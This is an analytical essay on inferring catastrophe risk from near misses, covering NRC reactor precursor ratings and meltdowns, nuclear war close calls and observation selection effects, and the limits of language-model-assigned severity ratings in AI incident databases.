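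The NRC's 2024 list of significant precursors contains 57 events, the earliest from 1969 and the latest from 2002. (A notice in the Federal Register (2026) reports that no event at a commercial nuclear plant met the criteria for an "abnormal occurrence" in fiscal 2025, and any significant precursor would have.) The list leaves out Three Mile Island because it was an actual meltdown. The 57 probabilities add up to 1.064.

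| Conditional core damage probability | Events | Sum | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 or more | 2 | 0.700 | 66% |
| 0.01 to 0.1 | 12 | 0.230 | 22% |
| 0.001 to 0.01 | 43 | 0.134 | 13% |

The near misses add up to about one expected meltdown, and there was one. This is encouraging, but a single meltdown is a weak test. If the true expected number was 1.06, the chance of exactly one meltdown was 37%. The chance would still have been 25% if the true expected number was a third as large, and 13% if it was three times as large.

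Leaving out Three Mile Island also biases the comparison a little. Suppose ten similar events each have a 10% chance of causing a meltdown, and one of them does. The ten probabilities add up to 1, which is the correct total. Adding only the nine near misses gives 0.9, and adding the meltdown as a certainty brings that to 1.9. Wheatley and colleagues criticise the NRC for rating Three Mile Island at 1 in its estimates, since the valve that stuck open there could have closed. The fair total for the American record is 1.064 plus the probability that Three Mile Island would end in a meltdown, estimated as if the outcome were unknown.

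The NRC warns that the older ratings may be too high, because analysts used simplified calculations until 1992. Of the 57 events, 54 happened before then. The NRC also warns that screeners in the 1970s and 1980s usually ignored the failure of a single piece of safety equipment if its backup still worked. Later analysis showed that such failures can qualify as precursors, so the old counts are probably too low.

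These two errors don't cancel out, because the missed failures would mostly be small, and even many of them would change the sum much less than overrating the largest events would. If the two largest ratings were three times too high, correcting them would lower the sum from 1.06 to 0.60. Removing all 43 events in the bottom row of the table would lower it only to 0.93.

The estimates were disputed from the start. The first study was controversial because its figure was so high, according to an early NRC account. It put the rate of severe core damage for 1969 to 1979 at between 1.7 and 4.5 per 1,000 reactor-years, NRC records show, with Three Mile Island among the main contributors. At that rate, the world's 400 or so reactors would now have a meltdown every seven to eighteen months.

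### Browns Ferry and Rancho Seco

Two events account for two thirds of the total. On 22 March 1975, an engineer at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama started a fire while using a candle to look for air leaks where cables passed through a wall. The fire burned through cables that controlled two reactors. One reactor lost its entire emergency core cooling system, and its operators could no longer monitor the power level in the core. They shut it down by hand and cooled it by opening relief valves and pumping in water with equipment meant for other jobs, including the pumps for the control rods. The NRC estimates that the fire had a 40% chance of leading to core damage.

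The other event happened at Rancho Seco in California on 20 March 1978. The power supply to some of the plant's instruments failed, which cut off the main flow of water to the steam generators, and the reactor shut down. Steam generators carry heat away from the reactor, so they need water even after a shutdown. The faulty instruments showed enough water, so the operators didn't promptly open the emergency water valves, and the steam generators boiled dry. The NRC rates this event at 30%.

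A similar power failure hit the instruments at Crystal River in Florida in February 1980. A relief valve stuck open and a steam generator boiled dry, but the emergency pumps started, and the operator left them running because most of the instruments had failed or were inaccurate. About 43,000 gallons of reactor water spilled into the containment building. The NRC rates Crystal River at 5 in 1,000, a sixtieth of the figure for Rancho Seco. An outsider might have put both events in the same category because they began with similar faults, or thought Crystal River worse because of the spill.

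American plants also appear to have improved more when precursors are weighted by probability. From 1969 to 1979, there were 41 significant precursors, or 3.7 a year. From 1980 to 2002, there were 16, or 0.7 a year. The yearly count fell about fivefold, but the yearly sum of the probabilities fell 34-fold, from 0.091 to 0.0027. Without Browns Ferry and Rancho Seco, the sum would still have fallen tenfold. Some of this drop may come from the inflated early ratings. Wheatley and colleagues divide by years of reactor operation and include smaller precursors. They find that the estimated risk dropped by two orders of magnitude after Three Mile Island, and they credit the improvements that the NRC ordered in response.

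A few events also dominate the recent record, though the total risk is much lower. Between 2015 and 2024, American plants had 74 precursors, the fewest in any ten-year period since the programme began. The NRC calculates that two of them, both losses of grid power, made up about 65% of the total risk. On average, each of those two carried about 67 times as much risk as one of the other 72. Preventing half of the 72 would have cut the count by almost half but the risk by only about a sixth. One more event as risky as those two would have raised the count by about 1% and the risk by about a third.

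Small precursors can matter. Wheatley and colleagues estimate the American core damage rate since 1980 at about 6 per 100,000 reactor-years, or 0.2 expected meltdowns over 3,440 reactor-years. The significant precursors of that period account for only 0.06 of the 0.2. Once the very large events stopped, most of the remaining risk came from events too small for the NRC's list of significant ones. Analysts had to weight each event to find this out.

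A fat tail would produce this concentration. Ayoub and Sornette (2022), in *Comprehensive empirical assessment of nuclear power risks*, rated precursors from a large worldwide database and found that their severities follow a Pareto distribution, with a separate "dragon king" group at the top. Severity here means how close an event came to a meltdown, not how much harm it did. The severities of the NRC's 57 events are distributed similarly. The Hill estimator gives an alpha of about 0.67, with a standard error of 0.09, though many of the ratings are rounded and the events come from very different periods.

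A tail of this kind ends at a probability of 1, where the event is a meltdown. That probability is 1,000 times the threshold for a significant precursor. Extending the fitted line to that point gives 57 × 1,000^(−0.67), or about 0.6 expected meltdowns. This is reasonably close to the one meltdown that occurred, but the estimate comes from the same ratings as the sum, so it isn't independent support.

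### Davis-Besse and Three Mile Island

On 24 September 1977, a false signal at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio closed a valve that supplied water to a steam generator. Pressure in the reactor rose, and a relief valve opened to lower it. The relief valve opened nine times and then stuck open, letting reactor coolant escape. After about 20 minutes, the operators worked out what was wrong and closed a second valve to stop the leak. The reactor was running at about 9% of full power, and the fuel was undamaged. The NRC estimates that the event had a 1 in 1,000 chance of leading to core damage, the minimum for a significant precursor.

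Eighteen months later, a reactor of similar design at Three Mile Island lost its water supply while running at nearly full power, and the same kind of valve stuck open. The operators didn't realise this for more than two hours. Their instruments seemed to show that the reactor had too much water, so they cut back the emergency cooling, and about half the core melted.

In early 1978, an engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, which had designed the reactors at Davis-Besse and Three Mile Island, warned colleagues that the sequence of events at Davis-Besse could damage the core of a reactor at full power. The warning didn't reach the operators at Three Mile Island.

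The estimate of 1 in 1,000 was not necessarily too low for Davis-Besse that day, when the reactor was at low power and its operators found the fault in time. But it doesn't account for how many other reactors had the same valve, the same misleading instruments and operators with the same training. To prevent the next accident, a regulator would have needed to consider the risk from the same failure at full power with a slower crew, which was far higher than 1 in 1,000.

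A relief valve of this type also stuck open or failed to close properly in three later events on the NRC's list: Crystal River in 1980 (rated 5 in 1,000), Davis-Besse again in 1985 (10 in 1,000), and Turkey Point in Florida in 1986 (1 in 1,000). By then, operators knew what had happened at Three Mile Island, and at Davis-Besse and Turkey Point they closed the backup valve.

The ratings were a much better guide to the overall risk of a meltdown than to how one would happen. By the day before Three Mile Island, 36 of the 57 events had happened, and their probabilities add up to 0.96. An analyst with those ratings could have warned that the industry was running a risk of about one meltdown a decade. But the analyst would have named fires and instrument failures as the likely causes, because the stuck valve at Davis-Besse contributed only about a thousandth of the total. Analysts calculated the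 ratings only after the accident, however, when they knew that a meltdown had happened and how.

Nobody could have used the list to predict which plant would have a meltdown, either. Three Mile Island's second reactor, the one that melted down, had one earlier significant precursor, in April 1978, when valves on its steam lines were slow to close. The NRC puts the chance that this event would have led to a meltdown at 6 in 1,000. Davis-Besse has seven events on the list, more than any other plant, including three within three months in 1977 and the corrosion of its reactor's lid, discovered in 2002. It has never had a meltdown, which isn't surprising, since the probabilities for its seven events add up to only 5%. Meltdowns, like airline crashes, are so rare that where they happen is largely a matter of chance, which is one reason to pool the record of a whole industry.

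### The world's five meltdowns

American plants have had only one meltdown, so the worldwide record allows a slightly better test. Wheatley and colleagues count five core damage accidents at commercial plants in about 15,000 reactor-years, one each at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl and three at Fukushima Daiichi. That is 3.3 per 10,000 reactor-years, with a 95% interval from 1 to 10.

Plant models often give much lower rates. At a rate of one in 100,000, we would expect 0.15 meltdowns over the same period, with an 86% chance of none. A single tsunami caused all three meltdowns at Fukushima, and Chernobyl's design was unlike Western ones. If we therefore count Fukushima once and leave out Chernobyl, there are still two accidents, and the chance of two or more at that rate is about 1%.

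The comparison makes the models look slightly worse than they should, because one in 100,000 is the usual international target for new plants, and most of the experience comes from old ones, whose target is one in 10,000. At that rate we would expect 1.5 meltdowns, which is compatible with three separate accidents. The record gives good reason to doubt that reactors have been as safe, on average, as the lowest published figures imply, but it doesn't show that every plant was riskier than its own target.

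Near misses give a different prediction. Wheatley and colleagues rated precursors in four regions and estimated each region's core damage rate, keeping the contribution of actual meltdowns separate. Multiplying those rates by the years of operation gives the number of meltdowns the near misses imply.

| Region | Reactor-years | Meltdowns expected from near misses | Actual meltdowns |
|---|---|---|---|
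| United States | 4,300 | 1.1 | 1 |
| North and western Europe, Canada | 5,500 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Eastern Europe and the former Soviet Union | 2,300 | 1.1 | 1 |
| Japan, South Korea and India | 2,800 | 0.4 | 3 |

The total is 3.2 expected meltdowns, which is much closer than 0.15 to the five that occurred. The match is partly luck, because outside the United States Wheatley and colleagues had to convert scores on the International Nuclear Event Scale into probabilities, which they call very imprecise. Still, the estimates from near misses were roughly right in three of the four regions.

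### One cause, many failures

The fourth region's three meltdowns all came from the earthquake and tsunami of 11 March 2011. The tsunami also flooded a nearby plant, Fukushima Daini, which has four reactors. One of Daini's four outside power lines survived, and its operators avoided core damage. The table leaves out Daini's four near misses, which Wheatley and colleagues group with the Fukushima accident. Including them would roughly double the region's expected number, to 0.8, but they happened at the same time as the disaster, so they could not have warned of it.

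Adding up probabilities doesn't show whether meltdowns will happen one at a time or together. Suppose two reactors on the same coast each have a 1% chance of a meltdown. The expected number of meltdowns is 0.02 whether or not the failures are connected. But the chance that both reactors melt down is 1 in 10,000 if the failures are independent, and 1 in 100 if the same wave would cause both. The NRC rates events one reactor at a time, so two countries could have the same sum of ratings but very different chances of a disaster like Fukushima.

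Connected failures are also a problem inside a single plant. If each of two pumps fails once in 100 attempts, independently, both fail once in 10,000. If a tenth of each pump's failures have a cause that disables both, both fail about once in 1,000. Several of the NRC's significant precursors were failures of this kind. At Kewaunee in Wisconsin in 1975, resin beads leaked into a water tank and clogged the strainers of all the emergency pumps that drew on it. At Salem in New Jersey in 1983, two switches that should each have shut down the reactor automatically both jammed, then did so again three days later, and operators shut it down by hand each time.

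Models usually allow for this within one system, such as a set of pumps. Ayoub and colleagues point out that the models typically omit causes that affect several systems at once, such as a poor safety culture or bad procedures. In their own models, they assume that between 2% and 20% of failures spread within a system, and between 0.02% and 2% spread across the plant. They based the second range, which spans a factor of 100, partly on how often such failures appear in their database.

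A more basic weakness is that nobody can prove that a model includes every path to a meltdown. Wheatley and colleagues report that the NRC's models did not capture 30% of the American precursors of non-negligible significance between 2000 and 2010. One of the main benefits of studying precursors is finding paths that the designers missed, but a precursor has to happen before analysts can add it to the model. Even then, they rely on the model for the remaining steps to core damage, and it may be missing something there too.

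The omissions matter most for dangers from outside the reactor's own systems. Ayoub and Sornette attribute 95% of the risk from nuclear accidents to what they call exogenous factors. Yet only 52% of the 1,250 events worldwide in *The ETH Zurich Curated Nuclear Events Database* began outside the "nuclear island", the reactor and the systems closest to it. The two figures use different categories, since a fault in a plant's turbine hall is outside the nuclear island but is not an external hazard like a flood or an earthquake. Still, they suggest that events from outside are far more dangerous on average, which would make sense if such events tend to disable several safeguards at once.

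Ayoub and Sornette calculate that new designs focused on these factors could reduce accidents on Fukushima's scale to about one every 300 years across the world's reactors. Their estimate is for designs that engineers could build, and it depends on models that have been least complete for accidents of this kind.

The NRC has been slow to add hazards to its own models. It finished adding earthquakes to all of them in December 2017, more than six years after Fukushima, and added high winds, including hurricanes and tornadoes, by 2020. In 2024, most of the models still left out fires and floods that start inside the plant, even though the largest near miss on the NRC's list, at Browns Ferry, was a fire inside the plant. Analysts had to allow for these hazards separately, often with rough estimates or judgment.

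## What can near misses show when the catastrophe has never happened?

Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945, so analysts have no nuclear war to compare with the close calls since then. For American reactors, they could compare the precursors with one actual meltdown. *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War* (Baum, de Neufville and Barrett, 2018) defines nuclear war as any attack by one state on another with nuclear weapons, so even a single bomb would count.

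### Two false alarms

On 9 November 1979, a technician at NORAD, the command that watches for attacks on North America, loaded a training tape into a live computer, which reported a major Soviet missile attack. Missile crews went on high alert and bomber crews prepared to take off. Early-warning radars and satellites showed no sign of an attack, so officers ended their emergency conference after six minutes.

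*Too Close for Comfort* (Lewis, Williams and colleagues, 2014) describes a Soviet false alarm four years later. Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a satellite system reported that five American missiles were on their way. Stanislav Petrov, a lieutenant colonel covering a supervisor's shift, was supposed to pass the warning up immediately, because the leadership would have only eight to ten minutes to retaliate. But he thought five missiles were too few for a real first strike, and the system couldn't see the missiles' trails. He told his superiors it was a false alarm, then waited 15 to 20 minutes to find out whether he was right. The satellite had detected sunlight reflected off clouds.

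### Thirteen close calls or sixty

Lewis and colleagues' report for Chatham House, a British research institute, lists 13 close calls between 1962 and 2002. Baum and colleagues list 60 incidents between 1945 and 2018. Sorting both lists into the same four groups shows the difference most clearly.

| Kind of incident | Lewis and colleagues | Baum and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Wars and crises that might have escalated | 6 | 34 |
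| False alarms | 6 | 15 |
| Loss of control over weapons, or attempts to obtain them or their materials | 1 | 8 |
| Accidents with weapons | 0 | 3 |

Lewis and colleagues included only cases in which misjudgment or misperception nearly led someone to use nuclear weapons. They left out accidents, as well as the Berlin crisis of 1961, because they thought deliberate hedging had driven that crisis. Baum and colleagues included anything that might have threatened to become a nuclear war. Their list includes the Second World War, the only entry that did become one. It also includes an attempt by Islamic State to acquire "red mercury", a nuclear material that doesn't exist, and verbal threats by North Korea and Donald Trump.

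Other lists give different counts. *12 Times We Came Close to Using Nuclear Weapons* (Lewis and Aghlani, 2016) lists one case fewer than the original Chatham House report. Bennett counts 12 cases in which leaders used nuclear weapons or may have considered using them, and 13 close calls with accidental or unauthorised detonation.

All these counts are probably too low. Governments keep such incidents secret, and researchers know little about any in China or North Korea. Lewis and colleagues warn that their cases may be only a small fraction of the total. After the NORAD alarm, an American official wrote that "false alerts of this kind are not a rare occurrence".

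### What a clean record can rule out

The 3/n rule, which capped the risk of each close encounter over the Potomac, assumes that trials are independent and that each has the same chance $p$ of ending in catastrophe. Its 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which a clean record of $n$ trials would have had only a 5% chance:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \quad \text{so} \quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

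The upper bound is 3.7% a year if each of the 81 years since 1945 is a trial, or 5% per close call if each of the 60 incidents is. Leaving out the Second World War raises the per-incident bound to 5.1%. Counting from 1955, when Hellman, an engineer at Stanford, says the era of nuclear deterrence began, would raise the yearly bound to 4.2%.

These limits are loose. At 3.7% a year, the world could expect a nuclear war about every 27 years. The chance of getting through 81 years without one would have been 44% at a risk of 1% a year and 92% at 0.1% a year, so a tenfold reduction in risk only about doubles the chance of such a record.

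Finding more close calls doesn't lower the upper bound on the yearly risk. If historians doubled the list to 120, the bound per close call would halve, but there would be twice as many close calls a year. Either way, we can conclude only that the expected number of nuclear wars over the whole period was below about three. Likewise, a longer list of AI incidents without a catastrophe lowers the bound per incident but not the bound per year.

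### Where the estimate starts

To get a best estimate rather than an upper bound, a Bayesian starts with a *prior*, a judgment of how likely each possible level of risk is before looking at the record, and then updates it. With one simple family of priors, someone who first puts the yearly chance of war at 1 in $k$ should put it at 1 in $k + n$ after $n$ years of peace.

Someone who started at 1 in 2 would now be at 1 in 83, and someone who started at 1 in 10 would be at 1 in 91, so the record is long enough to correct very pessimistic priors and bring them close together. But someone who started at 1 in 1,000 would have barely moved, to 1 in 1,081, because the record is too short to test such an optimistic prior.

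Lundgren (2013), in *What Are the Odds?*, used Bayesian methods to estimate the chance that a nuclear war would have happened during the previous 66 years through an international crisis, an accident or misperception, or the escalation of a conventional war. His estimate was above 50%. If the risk was constant, that means at least 1% a year, close to what the two pessimists above would now believe. The estimate is reasonable, but it depends on the prior, and a different prior could give a figure a tenth as large from the same 66 years.

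### Are the trials independent?

The calculations so far treat years or close calls as independent and equally risky, which is doubtful. Five of the 60 incidents happened in October 1962, during the Cuban Missile Crisis. Officers are also more likely to believe a false alarm during a crisis than on a quiet day. *How to Think About Nuclear Crises* (2019) adds that scholars usually assume nuclear crises share a logic but disagree about what it is.

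An average doesn't show whether most of the danger fell in a few years. Suppose the crisis of 1962 had a 30% chance of ending in nuclear war and each of the other 80 years had a 0.1% chance. The average risk would be about 0.5% a year, well within the bound, and the chance of no war in the whole period would be 65%. But a government entering a similar crisis would need to know about the 30% risk. With only one such crisis on record, the upper bound on that risk is 95%.

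Close calls also change what happens next. After the 1979 alarm, NORAD changed its rules on the evidence needed before a launch, but false alarms continued. In June 1980, a faulty computer chip led a general to tell the president's national security adviser that 2,200 Soviet missiles were coming. A minute before the adviser was due to notify the president, the general called back to say that no other system had detected them.

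Although Hellman accepts that the risk has varied greatly, he uses a constant rate in his model. This is defensible for a forecast over many decades, since nobody knows when the next crisis will come, but a constant rate is a poor estimate of the risk in any particular year.

### Danger or resilience?

Lewis and colleagues conclude from their 13 cases that the world has been lucky. In their view, individuals prevented disaster several times, often by disobeying orders or protocol, and others in their place might not have.

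Tertrais (2017), in *“On the brink”—really?*, sees much the same history as evidence of resilience. He argues that, with rare exceptions, the people in charge of nuclear weapons have been careful, and that the incidents ranged from "not-so-close" to "very distant". Gavin (2020), in *How Dangerous?*, suggests there has arguably been no real threat of thermonuclear war since the Cuban crisis. Arms Control Wonk's *Why No Mushroom Clouds?* (2019) takes a middle position, giving deterrence only part of the credit for the long peace.

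A simple calculation counts against the most alarming estimates. *Nuclear war anthropics* quotes a podcast in which the host, Julia Galef, told the philosopher Toby Ord that she would have given many of the near misses about a 25% chance of leading to war. But with so many chances that high, the absence of a war would be surprising, so she doubted her ability to judge the odds. If all 13 cases on the Chatham House list had carried a 25% chance, the world would have had only a 1 in 42 chance of avoiding war.

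So 25% is probably too high as an average. But if each near miss had a 5% chance of leading to war, the chance of avoiding war in all of them would still have been only 51%. The record is consistent both with safeguards that worked every time and with luck at roughly even odds.

Some researchers would give each incident its own probability anyway. The statistician Spencer Graves proposes listing incidents, modelling the time between them, and estimating the chance that a repeat of each would lead to war. When a critic called this speculation, he replied that refusing to speculate in practice means treating the probability as negligible. His reply is a good reason to make the estimates, but it doesn't make them more accurate. Baum and colleagues chose not to rate how close their 60 incidents came to war, because experts disagree so much about the history.

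### How many barriers were left?

The best way to settle the dispute would be to count the independent barriers that remained between each close call and a nuclear explosion. If each barrier fails one time in ten, an incident with one barrier left has a 10% chance of ending in an explosion, and an incident with three left has a 0.1% chance.

In Baum and colleagues' model of the American warning system, an alarm passes through three conferences. The first assesses the alarm, the second assesses the threat, and the third briefs the president, who may then decide to launch. The 1979 false alarm reached the second conference. This case supports Tertrais because, to cause a launch, the alarm would still have had to get through that conference, the third one and the president's decision, while radars and satellites that didn't depend on the faulty data showed no attack.

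An accident in January 1961 supports the other side. A bomber lost a wing near Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two nuclear bombs. On one of them, five of the six safety devices failed. Rethink Priorities' *How likely is a nuclear exchange between the US and Russia?* quotes a declassified report that credits "one simple, dynamo-technology, low voltage switch" with preventing a major catastrophe. Even if the bomb had exploded, that would not in itself have been a nuclear war.

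Other cases are harder to classify. If Petrov had passed on the warning, someone above him might also have recognised it as false, as Lewis and colleagues acknowledge. During the Cuban crisis, the American navy dropped practice depth charges near a Soviet submarine, the B-59, without knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. In some accounts, the captain wanted to fire and another officer, Vasili Arkhipov, refused. But the submarine's communications officer later recalled that Arkhipov calmed the captain down and that they were never close to firing deliberately. So Arkhipov's refusal may have been the last barrier to a launch, or the captain may never have been close to ordering one.

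It also matters whether a barrier would be there next time. In 1960, a new radar system registered the rising moon as a Soviet missile attack, with "99.9 percent certainty". NORAD dismissed the alarm partly because no other evidence supported it, which is how a warning system should work. But it also helped that the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was visiting New York that day, which was a coincidence and not a planned safeguard.

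Barriers can also weaken together, as a reactor's safeguards can. If a crisis frightens everyone enough to raise each barrier's failure rate from one in ten to one in two, three barriers let through one alarm in eight instead of one in 1,000.

With enough incidents, analysts could estimate how often most barriers fail by counting how many alarms got past each one. They can't do this for the last barrier, because nothing has ever got past it. In an early model, Hellman estimated from history that events capable of starting a crisis like the Cuban missile crisis happen about 0.06 times a year, and that a third of them become crises. He had no history for the two remaining steps, from crisis to the first use of a nuclear weapon and from there to full-scale war, so he assumed a chance of between 10% and 50% for each. This gives a risk of full-scale war between 1 in 5,000 and 1 in 200 a year.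 The whole 25-fold range comes from the two steps that have never happened, and even the first two figures rest on only three events. Engineers can fill such gaps for reactors by testing pumps and valves, but nobody can repeatedly test how a president who believed that missiles were coming would act.

### Would anyone be left to count?

If a nuclear war had killed everyone, nobody would be here to record it. This is an extreme case of an *observation selection effect*, a distortion that arises when what happened affects who is there to observe it. Milder cases are common. In an example from *Observer selection effects*, someone repeatedly chooses at random between two queues, one of which takes twice as long as the other. They join each equally often but spend two thirds of their waiting time in the slow one.

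Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, argue that this effect makes survivors underestimate the risk of extinction. Let $P$ be the chance that a catastrophe happens in some period, and $Q$ the chance that humanity survives it. Among histories that still contain people, the share with a catastrophe in their past is

$$\frac{PQ}{1 - P + PQ}$$

Suppose that a planet has a 50% chance of suffering the catastrophe ($P$) and that its inhabitants have a 10% chance of surviving it ($Q$). Of 20 planets like ours, on average ten escape the catastrophe, and one of the other ten keeps its inhabitants. Only one of the eleven planets still inhabited has a catastrophe in its past. Inhabitants who used this share as their estimate would put the risk at about 9%, when it was really 50%.

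The error grows without limit as $Q$ approaches zero. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that we should have no confidence in historical estimates of events that would certainly kill everyone. They write mainly about natural dangers, such as asteroids and supervolcanoes, but others have applied the argument to nuclear weapons. *Anthropic Arguments and MAD* (2013) describes the claim that the Cold War was an experiment in which people could only have observed success. Baum and colleagues think the effect makes the true risk of nuclear war higher than the historical frequency suggests.

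Near misses might help show whether we live in a safe world or a lucky one, because people survive them and can count them. Sandberg discussed this possibility in an interview with Wiblin and Harris (2018), *Oxford’s Anders Sandberg on solar flares, the annual risk of nuclear war*. Suppose each near miss had a 25% chance of killing everyone. A world would have a 24% chance of surviving five near misses, but only about a 1 in 31 million chance of surviving 60. If worlds vary widely in how many near misses they have, nearly all survivors would then have had only a few. A long record of near misses therefore suggests that they rarely lead to war.

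This check depends on how many near misses we should have expected, which nobody knows. It also depends on what counts as a near miss. Adding terrorists' failed attempts to buy uranium makes the list longer, but it doesn't make the other incidents any less dangerous. Sandberg himself called the argument "a very weak update" and thought mistakes in this kind of reasoning were very likely.

Thomas (2024) argues in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* that our inability to observe our own extinction does not bias estimates from the historical record. One reason to agree is that survival is evidence. Suppose someone takes a pill from one of two identical bottles, one harmless and the other containing a poison that kills nine people in ten. If they wake up, they should think it about 91% likely that the pill was harmless, even though they could not have observed their own death. On this view, the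 chance of surviving with a clean record is the same as the chance of a clean record, $(1-p)^n$, so the 3/n bound needs no correction. Defenders of a correction reply that survival can't count as evidence if nobody could have observed anything else.

The dispute matters less for nuclear war than for extinction, because most nuclear wars would leave observers. Lewis and colleagues cite research suggesting that even a limited war could put up to two billion people at risk of starvation. Billions of others would still be alive to remember it. In the earlier example, if humanity had a 90% chance of surviving the catastrophe instead of 10%, the planets' inhabitants would estimate its risk at 47%, close to the true 50%.

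We can also look only at close calls that someone would almost certainly have survived to record, even if they had ended in a nuclear explosion. Baum and colleagues' list has at least nine: three crises between India and Pakistan, two wars involving Israel, one involving South Africa, and three accidents with American bombs or missiles. None of them ended in a nuclear explosion, and observation selection can't explain that. But with only nine cases, the 95% upper bound on the chance of an explosion is 28% per case.

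## How severe are the AI incidents recorded so far?

The record of AI incidents is far longer than any list of nuclear close calls, and nearly every incident in the AI Incident Database now has a severity rating. Most of the ratings are low, but a language model assigned them from press reports, and its scale gives an aircraft fault that killed 346 people the same rating as it would give a disaster that killed 900,000. The ratings can help people find incidents worth studying, but they are a poor guide to how likely a catastrophe is.

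### What the records count

Anyone can submit a report to the AI Incident Database. Its editors review the submissions, which are mostly news stories, and group those about the same event into one numbered incident. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?* warns that the reports vary in quality and that voluntary reporting produces a biased sample.

The same initiative runs the AI Incident Tracker, which adds ratings to about 1,600 of these incidents. Mylius (2025) describes an early version in *Scalable AI Incident Classification*. A language model read all the reports on an incident, summarised them and listed the harms. A second request gave the model only the list and asked it to rate each harm. Mylius separated the steps because commentary in the original reports had contributed to misclassifications. The ratings run from 1 ("negligible") to 5 ("catastrophic"). The tracker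 began with ten types of harm, including physical harm, financial loss and privacy infringement, and now has 13. Because it rates individual incidents, it misses harms that build up across many events, such as job losses (MIT AI Risk Initiative, *AI Incident Tracker*).

Software summarizes and classifies the events in the OECD's monitor. The OECD's *Defining AI incidents and related terms* (2024) distinguishes five kinds of event.

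| OECD term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| AI incident | The development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, a violation of rights, or harm to property, communities or the environment |
| Serious AI incident | An incident that leads to a death or to a serious form of one of those harms |
| AI disaster | A serious incident that disrupts a community or society, perhaps beyond its ability to cope |
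| AI hazard | An event that could plausibly lead to an AI incident |
| Serious AI hazard | An event that could plausibly lead to a serious incident or a disaster |

These definitions contain no numbers, so an event counts as a serious incident whether it kills one person or ten thousand. Whether an event is a disaster depends partly on who suffers it, since a city might cope with a loss that would overwhelm a village. The definitions also have no separate category for near misses, so a model that almost caused a death and a report that warns of future deaths could both count as serious hazards.

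An older severity scale on the AI Incident Database scores harm and near-harm together. It classes an incident as "severe" if a small number of people were gravely injured or killed, or almost were. A count of severe incidents therefore doesn't show how many of them hurt anybody.

### What the ratings show

Giudici and colleagues analysed 1,498 incidents that they exported from the tracker in June 2026. The largest group, 567 incidents, involved malicious actors, such as fraudsters who use deepfakes (realistic fake video or audio). Failures and limitations of AI systems came next, with 314. Each incident in the tracker has 30 ratings, three for each of ten types of harm: one for direct harm, one for indirect harm, and one for harm the rater could infer.

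For direct financial harm, 1,166 incidents (78%) have a rating of 1, or "negligible", and ten (less than 1%) have the top rating of 5. The "negligible" rating includes incidents with no reported financial harm, which don't belong in a severity distribution. If a chatbot insults someone and nobody loses any money, for example, the financial rating is still 1. The 1,166 may therefore include few financial losses of any size. Giudici and colleagues' data also contain ratings of 0, so two ratings can mean "no harm".

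The ten ratings of 5 are puzzling too. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts using a scale based partly on Mylius's, and the top level for financial loss on that scale starts at $100 billion. If the tracker used the same threshold, its ten incidents would have cost at least $1 trillion in total, which is hard to believe. Either the tracker's threshold is lower or the language model counted something other than losses caused by the incident, such as a fall in a company's share price. Anyone fitting a tail to these data should check those ten incidents by hand, because they would largely determine the result.

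Giudici and colleagues' main index measures how unevenly the incidents are spread across the five levels. They suggest that categories with high values may warrant closer examination, but caution that a high value doesn't by itself mean greater severity. Environmental harm has the highest value, 0.4612, because almost every incident did negligible environmental harm or none. If every incident had a rating of 1, the index would be 0.4619, and the MIT AI Risk Initiative reports only one incident with a rating above 1 for direct environmental damage.

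The 96% figure for self-driving cars needs a similar correction. It combines 33 incidents rated negligible and 39 rated minor, out of 75, but these ratings measure impact on national security, not injuries. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* acknowledges that none of the fatal crashes is rated severe, including one in which an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018. All of them are rated below "substantial". The three incidents that reach that rating are a navigation app's failure during a wildfire, allegations that Tesla misrepresented its driver-assistance software, and a Cruise car dragging a pedestrian. The 96% is therefore not evidence that self-driving cars rarely hurt people badly. The study recommends the scale that crash investigators use, which runs from property damage to death.

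The ratings don't show that the tail is getting fatter, either. The MIT AI Risk Initiative found that the number of incidents with moderate or high severity in several categories almost doubled from 2023 to 2024. But incidents of all kinds were also roughly doubling each year in Trout and colleagues' index, so the number of severe incidents would have roughly doubled even if the severity distribution had stayed the same.

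### Why the ratings can't give a tail index

The upper levels of the scale are wide. In Saeri and colleagues' version, "substantial" physical harm means 1 to 99 casualties, "severe" means anything from 100 casualties to a million deaths, and "catastrophic" means more than a million. For financial loss, "substantial" runs from $1 million to $100 million. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) mentions a scam that cost $25.6 million, which would get the same rating as a $1 million loss.

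A scale with wide levels isn't useless if the boundaries are known. Suppose the levels count deaths, and a record has $F$ incidents that killed at least one person and $S$ that killed at least 100. If the tail is Pareto from one death upwards, a rough estimate of the tail index is

$$\hat{\alpha} = \frac{\ln(F/S)}{\ln 100}$$

With 200 fatal incidents, of which two killed at least 100 people, alpha is 1, and the chance that a fatal incident kills more than a million people is one in a million. If only one incident had killed at least 100, the estimate would be 1 in 8 million, and if four had, it would be 1 in 125,000. A difference of three incidents changes the estimate by a factor of 64. That range doesn't account for any doubt about whether the tail is Pareto.

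This calculation also needs a number at each boundary. Damage to democratic norms has no obvious number, so a 4 for that kind of harm can't be converted into a multiple of a 3. The scale also has no way to add up different kinds of harm. For example, in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) rated the psychological harm from using chatbots at level 3 in several categories but at level 4 in none, although regulators clearly treated it as severe.

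Rating errors make the top of the scale even less reliable. From spot checks, Mylius estimated that the tool's severity rating was one or two points away from a human's for about 20% of incidents. The MIT AI Risk Initiative now reports that the tool agrees with human experts about as well as two experts agree with each other, but it has not yet published the full study. Errors matter most at levels with few incidents. In Giudici and colleagues' data, 322 incidents have a direct financial rating other than 1 or 5. If the tool had wrongly rated about 3% of such incidents as 5, those errors would account for all ten incidents at that level.

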